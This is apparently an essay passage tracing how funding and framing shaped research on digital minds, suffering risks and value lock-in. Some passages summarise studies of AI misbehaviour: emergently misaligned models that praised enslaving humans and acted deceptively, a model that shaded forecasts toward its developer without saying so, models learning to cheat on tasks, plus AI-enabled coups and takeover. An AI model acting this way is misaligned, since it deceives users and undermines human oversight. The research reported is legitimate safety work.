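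A donor who supported digital minds in October 2025 would have been in much more respectable company than in June 2024. According to zdgroff, 22 of the 123 pages in Anthropic's document about its Claude 4 models concerned their possible moral status. The Digital Minds Newsletter reports that Google researchers held a conference on AI consciousness three years after the company fired Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had said its chatbot was sentient. The newsletter's writers work in the field and have reason to stress its progress, but these events are easy to verify.

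Moskovitz would also have had less to explain alone, as he had said he wanted. Other donors arrived as the subject became more respectable. Both changes fit his stated reasons, but because they happened together, it is impossible to tell which mattered more, or whether he simply had more time. Technical progress also contributed, because better models gave researchers more to test and gave companies a reason to take the question seriously. The evidence that palatability mattered is therefore stronger for the refusal than for the reversal, because Moskovitz gave his reasons for refusing and nobody explained the change.

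If he gave his real reasons, the timing was unfortunate for the field. Good Ventures stayed away when digital minds had few supporters and another donor would have made the most difference, and became willing to help after others had taken the risk.

### Digital minds funding in 2026

The Digital Minds Newsletter said only that Good Ventures "appears now open" to supporting this work, which doesn't mean it has made grants. Longview Philanthropy remained the most visible source of money. Its *Request for Proposals*, which closed on July 24, 2026, offered project grants, typically of $50,000 to $2 million, one- or two-year research fellowships paying $55,000 to $150,000 a year, and support for people moving into the field.

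The call defines the subject broadly enough to include people who doubt that AI systems feel anything. Longview Philanthropy wants research on whether models have good or bad experiences, and on the harm people may suffer if they wrongly believe that a model is conscious. It prefers "rigorous and open-minded approaches" to advocacy, is less likely to fund pure philosophy of mind, and wants applicants who understand how digital minds relate to catastrophic risks from AI. In *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview*, zdgroff (2026) adds that Longview is more interested than in 2025 in how society should respond if AI models have moral status, or if people believe that they do. Longview may just think these are the most useful questions, but they are also easier to defend to a sceptic than a programme to protect AI systems from bad experiences.

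New organisations appeared alongside the new money. The Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude’s Constitution* describes two founded in early 2026, Cambridge Digital Minds and Reciprocal Research, as well as projects on AI sentience at three training programmes, MATS, SPAR and the Future Impact Group. According to the same newsletter's *Functional Emotions and the Pope's Encyclical on AI*, even the Center for AI Safety, best known for its statement on extinction, published a paper on the "functional wellbeing" of AI systems.

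More attention to digital minds brought more opposition. In 2026 Pope Leo XIV stated in an encyclical on AI that AI systems do not have experiences or feel joy or pain. A coalition of unions, faith groups and AI researchers demanded "No AI Personhood", and the Digital Minds Newsletter also reports a warning from Yoshua Bengio that legal rights for AI systems might stop people from shutting down dangerous ones. A donor who worried in 2024 that work on digital minds would make AI safety look silly might now worry that it will make AI systems harder to switch off. Better wording would not answer Bengio's objection, because it is about the consequences of granting rights.

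## Suffering risks: guidelines on wording and a change of research subject

Researchers on digital minds eventually found donors without renaming their subject, but people who study suffering risks (s-risks) took a different approach. In 2019 their main organisation circulated guidelines on how to write about the subject, and by 2025 its best-known work was a set of experiments on language models that had no obvious connection to suffering in the far future.

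### An institute with an awkward subject

Volunteers founded the Foundational Research Institute, now the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), in July 2013. According to CLR's *Transparency*, it spent nothing that year and $28,422 in 2014. Kaj Sotala, who wrote for the institute, quoted its tagline, "We explain how humanity can best reduce suffering," in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala*.

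Hardly anyone objects to reducing suffering, but giving it special weight causes difficulty. Suppose a future contains 95 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. If both count equally, its value is 95 − 10 = 85. If suffering counts ten times as much, the value is 95 − 100 = −5, which is worse than an empty universe.

Some readers infer that human extinction would be good. The philosopher Toby Ord used this against negative utilitarianism, the view that only reducing suffering matters, writing in 2013 that a consistent believer would support destroying the world. Simon Knutsson (2019), a philosopher who had worked at the institute, replied that classical utilitarianism, which Ord favours, has a similar problem, because it implies that people should kill everyone and replace them with happier beings if that would maximise well-being. This is a fair philosophical point, but it would be unlikely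 to reassure a donor.

The audience added to the problem. The people most willing to think about the far future had often devoted their money or careers to preventing extinction, and they also wanted to keep AI under human control. Yet the institute's ranked list of *Open Research Questions* gave top priority, 10 out of 10, to comparing the suffering that controlled and uncontrolled AI would cause. The answer might be that control makes things worse, which would be unwelcome to someone who had spent ten years working on it.

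Sotala and Gloor (2017) made an argument with broader appeal, which readers can accept without giving suffering any special weight. They wrote that s-risks are comparable to extinction in severity and probability, and that people with many different values have an interest in preventing them.

### The 2019 guidelines

In March 2019 the institute and its parent, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), first wrote guidelines for talking about these subjects. *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes (shared)* (Vollmer, Torges and colleagues, 2019) covers blogs, talks, books, social media and scholarly publications. Its main recommendation was to write about practical ways to reduce s-risks without mentioning that the future could be bad overall.

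Under the guidelines, authors who still want to discuss that larger question should go beyond academic norms in presenting the best arguments against their own position, and mention where appropriate that many effective altruists accept those arguments. They should promote compromise with people who hold other values. They should describe suffering vividly only where the main point requires it, which is nearly the opposite of the usual advice to people who communicate about AI risk. Before publishing, they should consider whether their least sophisticated reader might come away wanting to increase extinction risk.

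Vollmer and colleagues were afraid of violence. They thought a person was especially likely to do harm if they held three beliefs together:

1. The future will probably contain more bad than good.
2. One should always do whatever seems best by one's own calculation, whatever common sense or other people say.
3. One should take ideas seriously and act on them, even in unconventional ways.

They already argued against the second belief but expected some people to hold it anyway. They did not want to discourage the third, which they considered central to effective altruism, so they proposed to promote the first belief less. They knew of no case of violence, and thought any attempt to cause extinction would probably fail or backfire and increase suffering.

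This reason has little to do with palatability, but Vollmer and colleagues also listed benefits that have a lot to do with it. If people came to associate the group with violence, AI alignment researchers might exclude it from their networks, and it would struggle to recruit talented people and attract large donors. They expected that following the guidelines would bring regular retreats with leading alignment researchers and better access to donors. They thought many of the recommendations were worth following for the sake of reputation, talent and funding alone.

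They did not ask anyone to lie, and they wanted authors who could not reconcile cooperation with honesty to "side with honesty". They also noted that most researchers focused on suffering expected, on empirical grounds, that the long-term future would be very positive, and prioritized s-risks because of strong moral assumptions or because the field was neglected. Such a researcher can write only about practical measures without hiding a gloomy forecast, but a reader may still not learn which moral assumptions led the researcher to the subject.

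Vollmer and colleagues also suggested circulating sensitive texts privately among researchers, and said EAF had raised awareness of s-risks this way. A count of publications on s-risks will therefore miss some of the work, most likely the work that is hardest to present.

### What the other side promised

Nick Beckstead, then a program officer at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wrote a companion document, *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (2019), for people who mainly want to prevent extinction. It lists endorsements from Open Philanthropy, 80,000 Hours, MIRI, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Center for Applied Rationality, and individual endorsements from Ord, Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill and the researcher Carl Shulman. These were among the most influential organisations and authors in the field.

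Beckstead asked authors to acknowledge that humanity might survive and still have a deeply flawed future, perhaps one with great suffering. They should avoid suggesting that longtermism is only about extinction. They should also state any assumption that people focused on suffering might reject, such as that it would be very good for many happy generations to exist. Where appropriate, they should mention ways to reduce astronomical harms, but only if they were comfortable doing so, the audience was receptive and they followed EAF's guidelines. He put this recommendation in bold because it mattered especially to EAF. He, too, told authors to put the truth first if they could not reconcile it with cooperation.

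A commenter on EAF's plans for 2020 thought the exchange was lopsided. People who hope for a flourishing future already have reason to worry about astronomical suffering, so they give up little by mentioning it. People focused on suffering had to present arguments against their own moral views. EAF replied that balanced arguments would persuade more effective altruists and that most of the feedback had been positive. The commenter accepted that the exchange might still be fair but saw a difference, and the documents support this. Beckstead asked authors to disclose their moral assumptions, whereas Vollmer and colleagues asked them to cite opposing views.

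### The million-dollar grant

In July 2019 Open Philanthropy awarded EAF $1 million over two years. Beckstead was one of the grant's two investigators. That month Stefan Torges, an EAF director, sent both sets of guidelines to Knutsson, by then a doctoral student at Stockholm University. Torges called them a "coordinated effort" and wrote that EAF would promote pessimism about the future, and s-risks themselves, "to a lesser extent". In return, EAF had been able to comment on important 80,000 Hours articles and on Ord's forthcoming book about existential risk.

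Knutsson objected, asked EAF to remove him from the institute's website, and published his criticism that October. He suspected that the grant had partly served to silence pessimistic views about ethics. A manager at EAF had given him the impression that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant without the guidelines. He also said he was told, in effect, that he could probably get funding himself if he followed them.

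Knutsson describes several attempts by EAF's directors to influence other people's work. Torges asked whether Knutsson had considered changing the title or abstract of "The World Destruction Argument", which a journal had already accepted, and offered to help. Knutsson refused and Torges dropped the matter. Jonas Vollmer, EAF's other director, told Knutsson that he might have discouraged someone from posting about the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum if the post had used a "world destruction" framing. Torges also contacted a philosophy professor who planned to argue in a seminar that it is not unreasonable to believe extinction would be good overall. Knutsson did not know what Torges said to the professor.

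In the autumn Knutsson asked Open Philanthropy whether it had made the grant conditional on the guidelines, whether anyone there had said that writing them would make a grant more likely or larger, and whether it had tried to influence what other grantees wrote about ethics. Knutsson reports that Open Philanthropy had nothing to add to the page announcing the grant. He also asked Torges at EAF whether Beckstead had edited EAF's document or had wanted it to recommend his own doctoral dissertation, as it did. According to Knutsson, Torges first said that he could not share more information, and later that EAF was not interested in discussing the issue with him.

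The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) published part of the answer that December in its plans for 2020, where it wrote that it had worked with Beckstead to develop the guidelines. It expected its own guidelines to reduce the risk of violence and to make major funders more interested in s-risks, "including the Open Philanthropy Project's grant". It also made the guidelines public and admitted that it should have done so sooner and sought feedback more systematically.

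EAF therefore confirmed that it had coordinated with Beckstead and that it saw a link between its wording and its funding. The claim that Open Philanthropy set a condition depends on Knutsson's impression of one conversation. He had seen a July version, which EAF would not give him again, and he thought EAF had softened some passages by September after his criticism. Outsiders can't check this without the July version.

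Knutsson also doubted that fear of violence was the real motive, because several of Beckstead's endorsers had promoted utilitarian ideas that could also seem to justify killing. This is his weakest argument, because Beckstead's document warns about that danger and recommends that people on Beckstead's own side cite essays against acting alone on a moral calculation.

This may well have been ordinary cooperation. Both sides made promises, and both told authors to put the truth first. A foundation that spends heavily on preventing extinction may reasonably prefer a grantee whose readers are unlikely to want extinction. EAF had also improved in ways unrelated to wording, by refining its strategy and starting a technical research agenda. In May 2019 it held a workshop near San Francisco for 21 researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI, MIRI and elsewhere, who said it was about four times as valuable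 as what they would otherwise have been doing. Open Philanthropy may simply have thought the research had become good enough to fund.

But a grantee who knows what a funder prefers can adapt without any formal condition. Palatability probably helped EAF get the grant, in that Open Philanthropy was happier to support s-risk research from people who did not publicly argue that the future might be bad. There was no obvious reason to revise estimates of the danger that summer. Knutsson called his former colleagues well-meaning. The secrecy seems harder to defend than the guidelines, since someone reading a carefully balanced article could not know that its author might be following them.

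### From ethics to bargaining

EAF was also changing what it studied. It said that, after feedback from others in the field, it had decided to do less public moral advocacy and more research on reducing s-risks, which it considered more urgent anyway. The shift is visible in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research*, a list of 144 publications and other outputs since 2009. It labels five items from 2017 as ethics, including an essay arguing that pleasure is valuable only as a means, but only one from 2018, one from 2020, and none since.

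The new subject was conflict between AI systems. In late 2019, EAF announced the research agenda "Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence", whose main author was the statistician Jesse Clifton. The worry was that powerful AI systems, or people using them, might make threats against anyone who cares about others. An AI system could threaten to create enormous numbers of suffering minds unless a rival handed over resources, and carry out the threat if bargaining failed.

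One proposed defence is a *surrogate goal*. Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI system that cares about people also adopts a sincere dislike of marble spheres. If it dislikes the spheres enough, a blackmailer gains as much by threatening to make spheres as by threatening to torture someone. If negotiations then fail, the blackmailer makes the spheres and nobody suffers. Tobias Baumann, who wrote about the idea in 2017, pointed out obstacles to making it work.

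Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer later developed a more general version called *safe Pareto improvements*. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party better off, whatever strategies they started with.

The original concern largely remained after this change, since suffering is still the reason given in the agenda's preface for studying threats. But researchers could now work on it with game theory, and their results would also interest people who fear an ordinary war between AI systems. EAF called several other topics very important, including sadistic leaders and rights for digital minds, but left them out because it said they did not fit the agenda's scope.

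The timing suggests that respectability doesn't explain the whole change of subject. Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, three years before the guidelines, so some of the institute's researchers evidently thought bargaining was important before anyone asked them to write less pessimistically. More of the organisation began working on it in 2019.

EAF then received more money, but funding was not its only constraint. Each year of the two-year Open Philanthropy grant was worth about half of EAF's 2020 budget of $994,000, which also covered fundraising and other projects. EAF's fund for outside research had $600,000 that it could not spend, partly because it had failed to hire someone to help choose grants. EAF also fell short of its own goals for written research, and a change of wording would not have fixed either problem quickly.

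### Cooperation without the word suffering

The Cooperative AI Foundation moved furthest from the original description of this work. The Effective Altruism Foundation had opened its plans for 2020 by naming s-risks as its mission. The Cooperative AI Foundation funds research meant to make advanced AI systems better at cooperating, in ways that help everyone, and describes its mission and activities without using the word "suffering".

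The foundation attracted people who probably would not have joined an institute for studying astronomical suffering. Its trustees include Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, two senior researchers at Google DeepMind, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister. Clifton is also a trustee. AISafety.info's *What is the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)'s research agenda?* says that the foundation shares personnel with CLR but is not formally affiliated with it and does not focus only on s-risks.

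Part of the original worry remains, though less prominently. The foundation warns that an AI system that can commit to a fair agreement could use the same ability to commit to coercive threats, so it wants research that improves cooperation faster than coercion. It has also helped pay for CLR's research on whether certain kinds of training make AI systems spiteful. So a foundation with a very broad mission was willing to fund one of the darker questions about s-risks, though it is unclear how much of its money goes to such questions.

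Its $15 million came from a single donor that needed little persuading. The EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures* dates the commitment to May 2021, when the donor, now Macroscopic Ventures, was called the Center for Emerging Risk Research. That September it gave another $3 million to help set up a laboratory for Conitzer at Carnegie Mellon University. According to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*, the donor focuses on conflict, misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people, and AI welfare. These are close to the topics EAF listed in 2019, inside and outside its agenda.

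The broader name therefore seems to have done more to attract collaborators than to raise money. Macroscopic had about $200 million in assets in 2022 and would presumably have supported this kind of research under a less attractive title. But its money could not so easily have gotten Horvitz interested in s-risks. The $15 million was also about fifteen times EAF's budget for 2020, so even a small share of it spent on threats and spite could exceed what the original institute had ever been able to spend on them.

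Macroscopic Ventures made about $30 million in grants in 2025. It now states an upper limit of $100 million a year, which also covers investments and work on animal welfare. Its early investments included two Anthropic funding rounds, so some of the money that might fund s-risk research depends on the success of a company building powerful AI.

### A sudden shortage of money

While the Cooperative AI Foundation was getting started, CLR became an independent charity. A funding shortfall forced it to cut its planned 2023 budget by 30%. Staff took voluntary pay cuts, and with these savings CLR had enough money for six months. It sought at least $750,000, and ideally $3.18 million, to rebuild its reserves and expand slightly.

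The guidelines had made s-risks more acceptable to people already in the field, but the Center on Long-Term Risk wrote in its fundraising appeal that its care in discussing s-risks limited how it could reach new people. It had contacted over 150 people who might contribute, and thought perhaps five to ten could become really valuable members of its community. It expected growth to stagnate without wider outreach.

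Technical language did not guarantee an audience either. CLR's posts on when technical work reduces conflict between AI systems received little engagement on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Nate Soares of MIRI credited CLR with small amounts of progress on a job that nobody else was even trying to do, but said it had spent effort on obvious dead ends. This suggests that the research was also neglected because some people accepted the threat model but doubted that the work would achieve much.

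### Experiments that everyone could use

In February 2025, CLR's leaders set out to make it better known. In *2025 Plans*, Taylor and Cook (2025) wanted most of its research to go into an "externally legible empirical agenda" on language models, which they hoped would develop skills relevant to s-risks and lead to collaboration with AI companies and other safety researchers. They planned to choose topics by tractability, fit with the team, and opportunities to work with outsiders. They called this "capacity-building research", acknowledging that its first purpose was to gain expertise and allies.

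They chose *personas*, the bundles of traits that a language model can display. CLR had by then contributed to a discovery that drew wide attention to personas. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan, Niels Warncke and others trained models to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. On subjects unrelated to programming, the models then asserted that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively.

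The researchers repeated the training with a dataset in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The broad misbehaviour did not appear, so the code alone could not explain it. The effect of training seemed to depend on what the trained behaviour implied about the model's character. A later version of the paper, published in *Nature*, reported misaligned answers in as many as half of cases for some models.

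Tan, Warncke and colleagues then led work on a remedy called *inoculation prompting*. During training, they add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, and they leave it out when the model is in use. In one test, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the researchers added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but kept answering in English. The instruction already accounted for the Spanish, so there was less pressure during training to change the model's general habits. CLR has since worked on flaws in the method. For example, prompts similar to the instruction tend to bring the unwanted trait back.

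Other researchers quickly took an interest. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) mentions follow-up work on emergent misalignment by OpenAI and Anthropic. It also reports that Anthropic, working partly in parallel, found that inoculation prompting can prevent the misalignment that results when a model learns to cheat on its tasks. None of CLR's earlier work on s-risks seems to have drawn similar interest from the companies building advanced AI.

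An AI system that is indifferent to people might kill them for their resources, but it has little reason to torture them. A sadistic or spiteful system does have a reason, so CLR considers malicious personas especially worrying for s-risks. This connection is plausible, but it takes a long chain of reasoning to get from a rude chatbot to astronomical suffering. The results probably spread because a researcher at OpenAI can use them without accepting any of that reasoning. The finding was also surprising and easy to test, and it came from a joint project with researchers outside CLR, so more agreeable wording explains only part of its spread.

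CLR gained less in money and staff than in reputation.

| Year | Finances | People |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 (all of EAF) | Budget of $994,000 | 7.4 full-time posts expected |
| 2023 | Planned budget cut by 30% | Voluntary pay cuts |
| 2025 | $400,000 sought for 2026 | Five staff in an outside headcount |
| 2026 | No new fundraising target in the summer update | Eight summer fellows |

The figures cover different activities, but they show no sign of rapid growth. Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025, and Taylor, the research director, left in August. CLR received a record number of applications for its 2025 summer fellowship but took only four fellows, partly to mentor them well. The $400,000 was meant to pay for up to five new employees and more computing, and to keep twelve months of reserves. Macroscopic gave away 75 times that amount in the same year, so donors' discomfort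 with s-risks probably doesn't explain CLR's small size. Its repeated changes of leadership and limited capacity to supervise people seem more important.

A more mainstream subject may also make it easier for researchers to leave. Tan joined CLR from the 2025 fellowship and went on sabbatical in May 2026, perhaps permanently, to work with another organisation's alignment team. Earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo left for OpenAI because he was mostly forecasting AI progress, which he thought was easier inside an AI lab. Small groups lose people for many reasons, but someone who can improve the training of language models has more potential employers than an expert on the ethics of extreme suffering.

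### Suffering returns to the agenda

By the end of 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had moved its research back towards its original subject. In July, its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) announced that its experimental team would narrow its focus from personas in general to malevolent ones. The resulting agenda, "Preventing Malevolent AI", replaced the earlier one and defines malevolent AI as AI that would be motivated "to deliberately create suffering given the opportunity". This is more explicit than anything in the 2025 plans, and it fits Taylor and Cook's idea of building a reputation first.

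Public descriptions have moved the other way. CLR used to say it wanted to prevent "suffering on an unprecedented scale". On its current *About us* page, it refers to "worst-case risks" and "harm on an unprecedented scale", but still names involuntary suffering as its main ethical concern. A visitor who reads only the first paragraph might take CLR for an ordinary AI safety group. The change of wording is therefore a poor guide to its research, much as it was for the American sex researchers who removed sensitive words from their grant titles.

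The experimental work still attracts more people than the theory. Of the eight fellows who started in June 2026, six worked on personas, one on safe Pareto improvements and one on general strategy for reducing s-risks. CLR also supervised 15 trainees on language model projects through SPAR. It considers safe Pareto improvements one of the most robust ways to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems, but says very limited capacity is holding the work back. In August it planned a four-week online course to find more people. It was also studying part of the theory experimentally, by testing whether language models make commitments that would rule out such improvements later.

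A few of CLR's newer results would interest almost anyone who uses AI. It contributed to a study of "value leakage", in which models' own preferences affect their answers to practical questions. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was considering investing in Anthropic, its developer, than in OpenAI. It mostly didn't mention this influence. The study is useful for detecting hidden motives, but a preference for the developer's shares is very different from a desire to cause suffering.

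One of the institute's earliest concerns has received less attention. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (jonleighton and david-veldran, July 2026) argues that researchers overlook AI systems that faithfully adopt human values which give too little weight to suffering. Such systems might preserve today's moral mistakes indefinitely without being malevolent or at war with one another. Neither of CLR's two main agendas is aimed at this case. It would be hard to study with a language model, and researchers who raise it have to tell people trying to align AI with human values that those values may be part of the problem.

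## Value lock-in: from the far future to coups and concentrated power

An AI system that faithfully preserved today's moral mistakes would be a case of value lock-in and could also cause suffering. The first writers on lock-in asked whether anything about a society could stay fixed for millions of years. Much of the work since 2025 has been about a question closer to ordinary politics, whether a person or group could use AI to seize power.

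### From a single world power to lasting values

Nick Bostrom supplied the central concept, the *singleton*, in 2005 and later discussed it in *Superintelligence*. A singleton is a single world power, which could be a tyrant or a democratic world government. The physicist Jess Riedel later used the concept to define lock-in. As *What is lock-in?* summarises Riedel's definition, values are locked in if a singleton run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) holds them and they don't change over time.

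The economist Bryan Caplan asked in 2008 whether a totalitarian government could last. He thought the Soviet Union and communist China had changed mainly because their leaders died and their successors had different ideas. Soviet party members had also lost faith because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A totalitarian world government would have no freer neighbours, and longer lifespans could ease the problem of succession. Caplan gave a 5% chance that such a government would arise within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand more.

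In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord counted permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction and an irreversible collapse of civilisation. He distinguished dystopias that nobody wants, those that a small group forces on everyone else, and those that most people want because they are mistaken about what is good.

The evidence that any of this could be permanent was thin. Holden Karnofsky relied on lock-in when he argued that this may be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he admitted that his treatment of it was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report behind it. The best he could cite was a set of informal notes, Riedel's *Value lock-in notes* (2021), which argued that once machines can do almost every task at least as well as people, it will be technically feasible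 for an AI system to fix its goals permanently.

William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, asked Lukas Finnveden to write the missing report, and drew on it for the lock-in chapter of *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Riedel had made his notes while working at Open Philanthropy, the field's main donor, and Finnveden wrote the report during an internship there. Open Philanthropy was evidently willing to employ people to work on the subject when it was at its most speculative.

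### How AI could keep an institution going

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which first appeared in October 2022, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman ask whether extremely stable institutions are possible, and mostly leave aside how likely they are. They assume AGI, which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They argue that an institution with AGI could store its founders' values exactly, staff itself with AI systems that pursue those values faithfully, and defend itself against everyone else.

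Written records preserve values badly, since nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a technology invented last year. An institution with AGI could keep an entire mind, perhaps a copy of a human brain running on a computer, and ask it about new cases. Ordinary error correction would protect the stored data. As an invented example, suppose the institution keeps several copies of each bit, each copy has a 1% chance of corruption per year, and a program resets all the copies once a year to whatever the majority shows. With three copies, the chance of a wrong majority in a given year is about 1 in 3,400. With 21 copies, the chance of any wrong majority in a billion years is about 1 in 30 million. This works only if the errors are independent, so the institution would also have to keep the copies far enough apart that a single earthquake couldn't destroy them all.

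Keeping the AI staff faithful is harder, because an AI system has to learn about the world and its values might shift as it learns. For important decisions, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system and tell it only what it needs to know. It could also have many systems with slightly different histories vote. A very conservative institution could ban any philosophical inquiry that might change its values. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate this drift, but they are less sure of this step than of the storage.

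They then go through what has brought down or changed governments in the past.

| Source of change | Past example | What AGI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign powers | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | A world government would have no foreign enemies |
| Ageing and death | Changes of leader in the Soviet Union and China | AI systems don't age, and copies can replace them |
| New technology | Printing helped Protestantism spread | A dominant power with unlimited loyal AI workers could stay ahead of any rival that new technology favoured |
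| Rebellion | Soldiers who join a coup or let it happen | Loyal AI systems could replace the soldiers |

They conclude that a society stable for millions of years on Earth is feasible, especially if it is willing to give up economic growth and technological progress. They are less confident about trillions of years, partly because aliens might interfere, but still give that at least a 20% chance.

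All this assumes that someone first solves alignment. Finnveden and colleagues accept that otherwise misaligned AI systems will probably end up in charge. The economist Robin Hanson criticised MacAskill's version, arguing that living forever wouldn't be enough to keep anyone's values stable. The report also cites Anders Sandberg's analysis, which found that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. If that is right, death has mattered less than Caplan thought, and the argument that tyranny could last depends mainly on AI's ability to prevent rebellion and foreign interference.

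Finnveden and colleagues accept that some stability could be good. People might want to protect basic rights forever or permanently ban weapons that could destroy civilisation, and some stability may be needed to prevent a worse lock-in later. So part of the original subject was which features of society, if any, people should make permanent.

### Arguments that leave out the far future

While this work was under way, several people in the same movement were advising colleagues to stop talking about the far future. In early 2022 the AI researcher Neel Nanda argued that a 1% chance of existential catastrophe from AI within his lifetime was enough to justify working on it, with no need for longtermism. That April, Scott Alexander (2022), a widely read blogger, noticed that longtermism was taking up more and more of effective altruism's branding. In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* he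 preferred to talk about existential risk, because listeners would then argue about whether everyone might die soon instead of whether anyone can affect the year 30,000. Matthew Yglesias told general readers much the same in Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*

Claire Zabel, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's grants for recruiting people to work on existential risk, gave similar advice in June. MacAskill recalled in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) that she wanted outreach to emphasise existential risk and transformative technology more, and longtermism and effective altruism less. Her advice mattered more than a blogger's because her team helped pay for the programmes through which many newcomers entered the field.

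Some advocates were learning to make their case without the far future, but others were still promoting it to the public. *What We Owe the Future* came out that summer with a large publicity campaign. That September, the critic Émile Torres complained in the Salon article *Selling "longtermism"* (2022) that the longtermist movement depended on marketing and brand management.

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley made the most careful version of the new argument in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* Shulman had also co-written *AGI and Lock-in*, so the criticism of longtermism came partly from an insider. They objected that the longtermist argument would justify imposing extreme sacrifices on people alive today for a tiny reduction in existential risk, which voters would not accept. They argued instead that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which governments already use,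 justifies spending far more on preventing catastrophes than governments do now, even if future generations are given no weight.

Shulman and Thornley start from Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for catastrophe from AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

which is about 1.85% per decade at a constant rate. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a population of under 9 billion. An average American's chance of dying in one within ten years is therefore at least 5/9 of 1.85%, or about 1%. That is roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

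By this definition, a permanent dictatorship in which nobody dies isn't a global catastrophe. The calculation also treats Ord's whole 10% for AI as a risk of mass death, although an existential catastrophe, as Ord defines it, need not kill anyone. Shulman and Thornley still think governments should fund measures that mainly benefit the distant future, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation, to the extent that present voters care about the future. They also think longtermists should try to make voters care more.

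An example with invented numbers can compare two kinds of lock-in. Suppose 8 billion people are alive now, with an average of 40 years left each, and that if humanity survives, 8 billion people will be alive at any time for the next million years. Suppose also that a permanent dictatorship would make life worth 20% less to those alive now. If the whole world instead locked in a sincerely held moral mistake, those alive now would lose nothing by their own judgment. Over the long run, either kind of lock-in would destroy half of the future's potential value.

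| Outcome | Loss to people alive now, in years of life | Loss including future generations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 320 billion | 8,000 trillion |
| Permanent dictatorship | 64 billion | 4,000 trillion |
| Permanent shared mistake | 0 | 4,000 trillion |

Each kind of lock-in is half as bad as extinction if future generations count. If only people alive today count, dictatorship is a fifth as bad as extinction and the shared mistake isn't bad at all. The estimated harm from extinction also falls by a factor of 25,000, but the practical case for preventing it is mostly unchanged. A programme that cut the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would still save 8 million lives on average, which would justify a very large budget.

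These results depend on the inputs, and someone who expects a dictatorship to make life worse than death would rank it above extinction on either count. But the shared mistake scores zero on the first count however long it lasts. An advocate who switches to the present-day argument for good reasons, without ever feeling embarrassed about lock-in, will still have less to say about it and will mostly discuss the part that would hurt people soon.

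### Coups

Finnveden later co-wrote Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups with Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar. Coups fit the new style of argument well because the victims would be people alive today. The report also led to specific requests that AI companies audit their models for secret loyalties and that governments require military AI systems to obey the law, whoever gives the orders.

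The scenario also interested people who worried mainly about misaligned AI. In a LessWrong discussion that Forethought started about the report, one commenter argued that a human coup would make an AI takeover easier, because the plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them and would have few people left to control those systems. If so, safeguards against coups also protect against AI takeover.

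Donors had begun to talk about power concentration even earlier. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute offered up to $4 million for projects to reduce it, and in 2025 80,000 Hours ranked extreme power concentration second on its list of the world's most pressing problems. The summit survey of February 2026 found similar interest within the field.

A study of coups can end when someone has taken over, but most of the questions in *AGI and Lock-in* are about what happens afterwards. They include whether the new regime would last for ten years or a million, and whether its own AI systems could drift away from the ruler's values. A government that wants to prevent coups doesn't need the answers, since even a short dictatorship is bad enough, but someone choosing between work on coups and work on pandemics does, because lock-in's permanence made it seem comparable to extinction.

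### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe a lock-in that is also permanent but needs no dictator. In their scenario, AI removes institutions' need for human labour and weakens people's deliberate ways of steering them, such as strikes and boycotts. In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI systems do the work, labour's share falls towards zero, and most people can no longer afford what they now buy unless governments redistribute money.

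In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may even get richer while AI systems make more and more decisions. In the worse outcome, people can't afford land, energy or food because AI systems put them to more profitable use. The milder outcome would be hard to warn people about, since ordinary statistics would show a boom. It would also score close to zero in the table above if only present lives counted, although Kulveit and colleagues consider it an enormous loss of human potential.

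Kulveit and his co-authors call for research that differs from the usual alignment work, including ways to measure how much influence people have lost and studies of how large numbers of AI systems interact across a society. They concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this loss of influence. Kulveit's group, Alignment of Complex Systems at Charles University in Prague, is the main one working on the problem.

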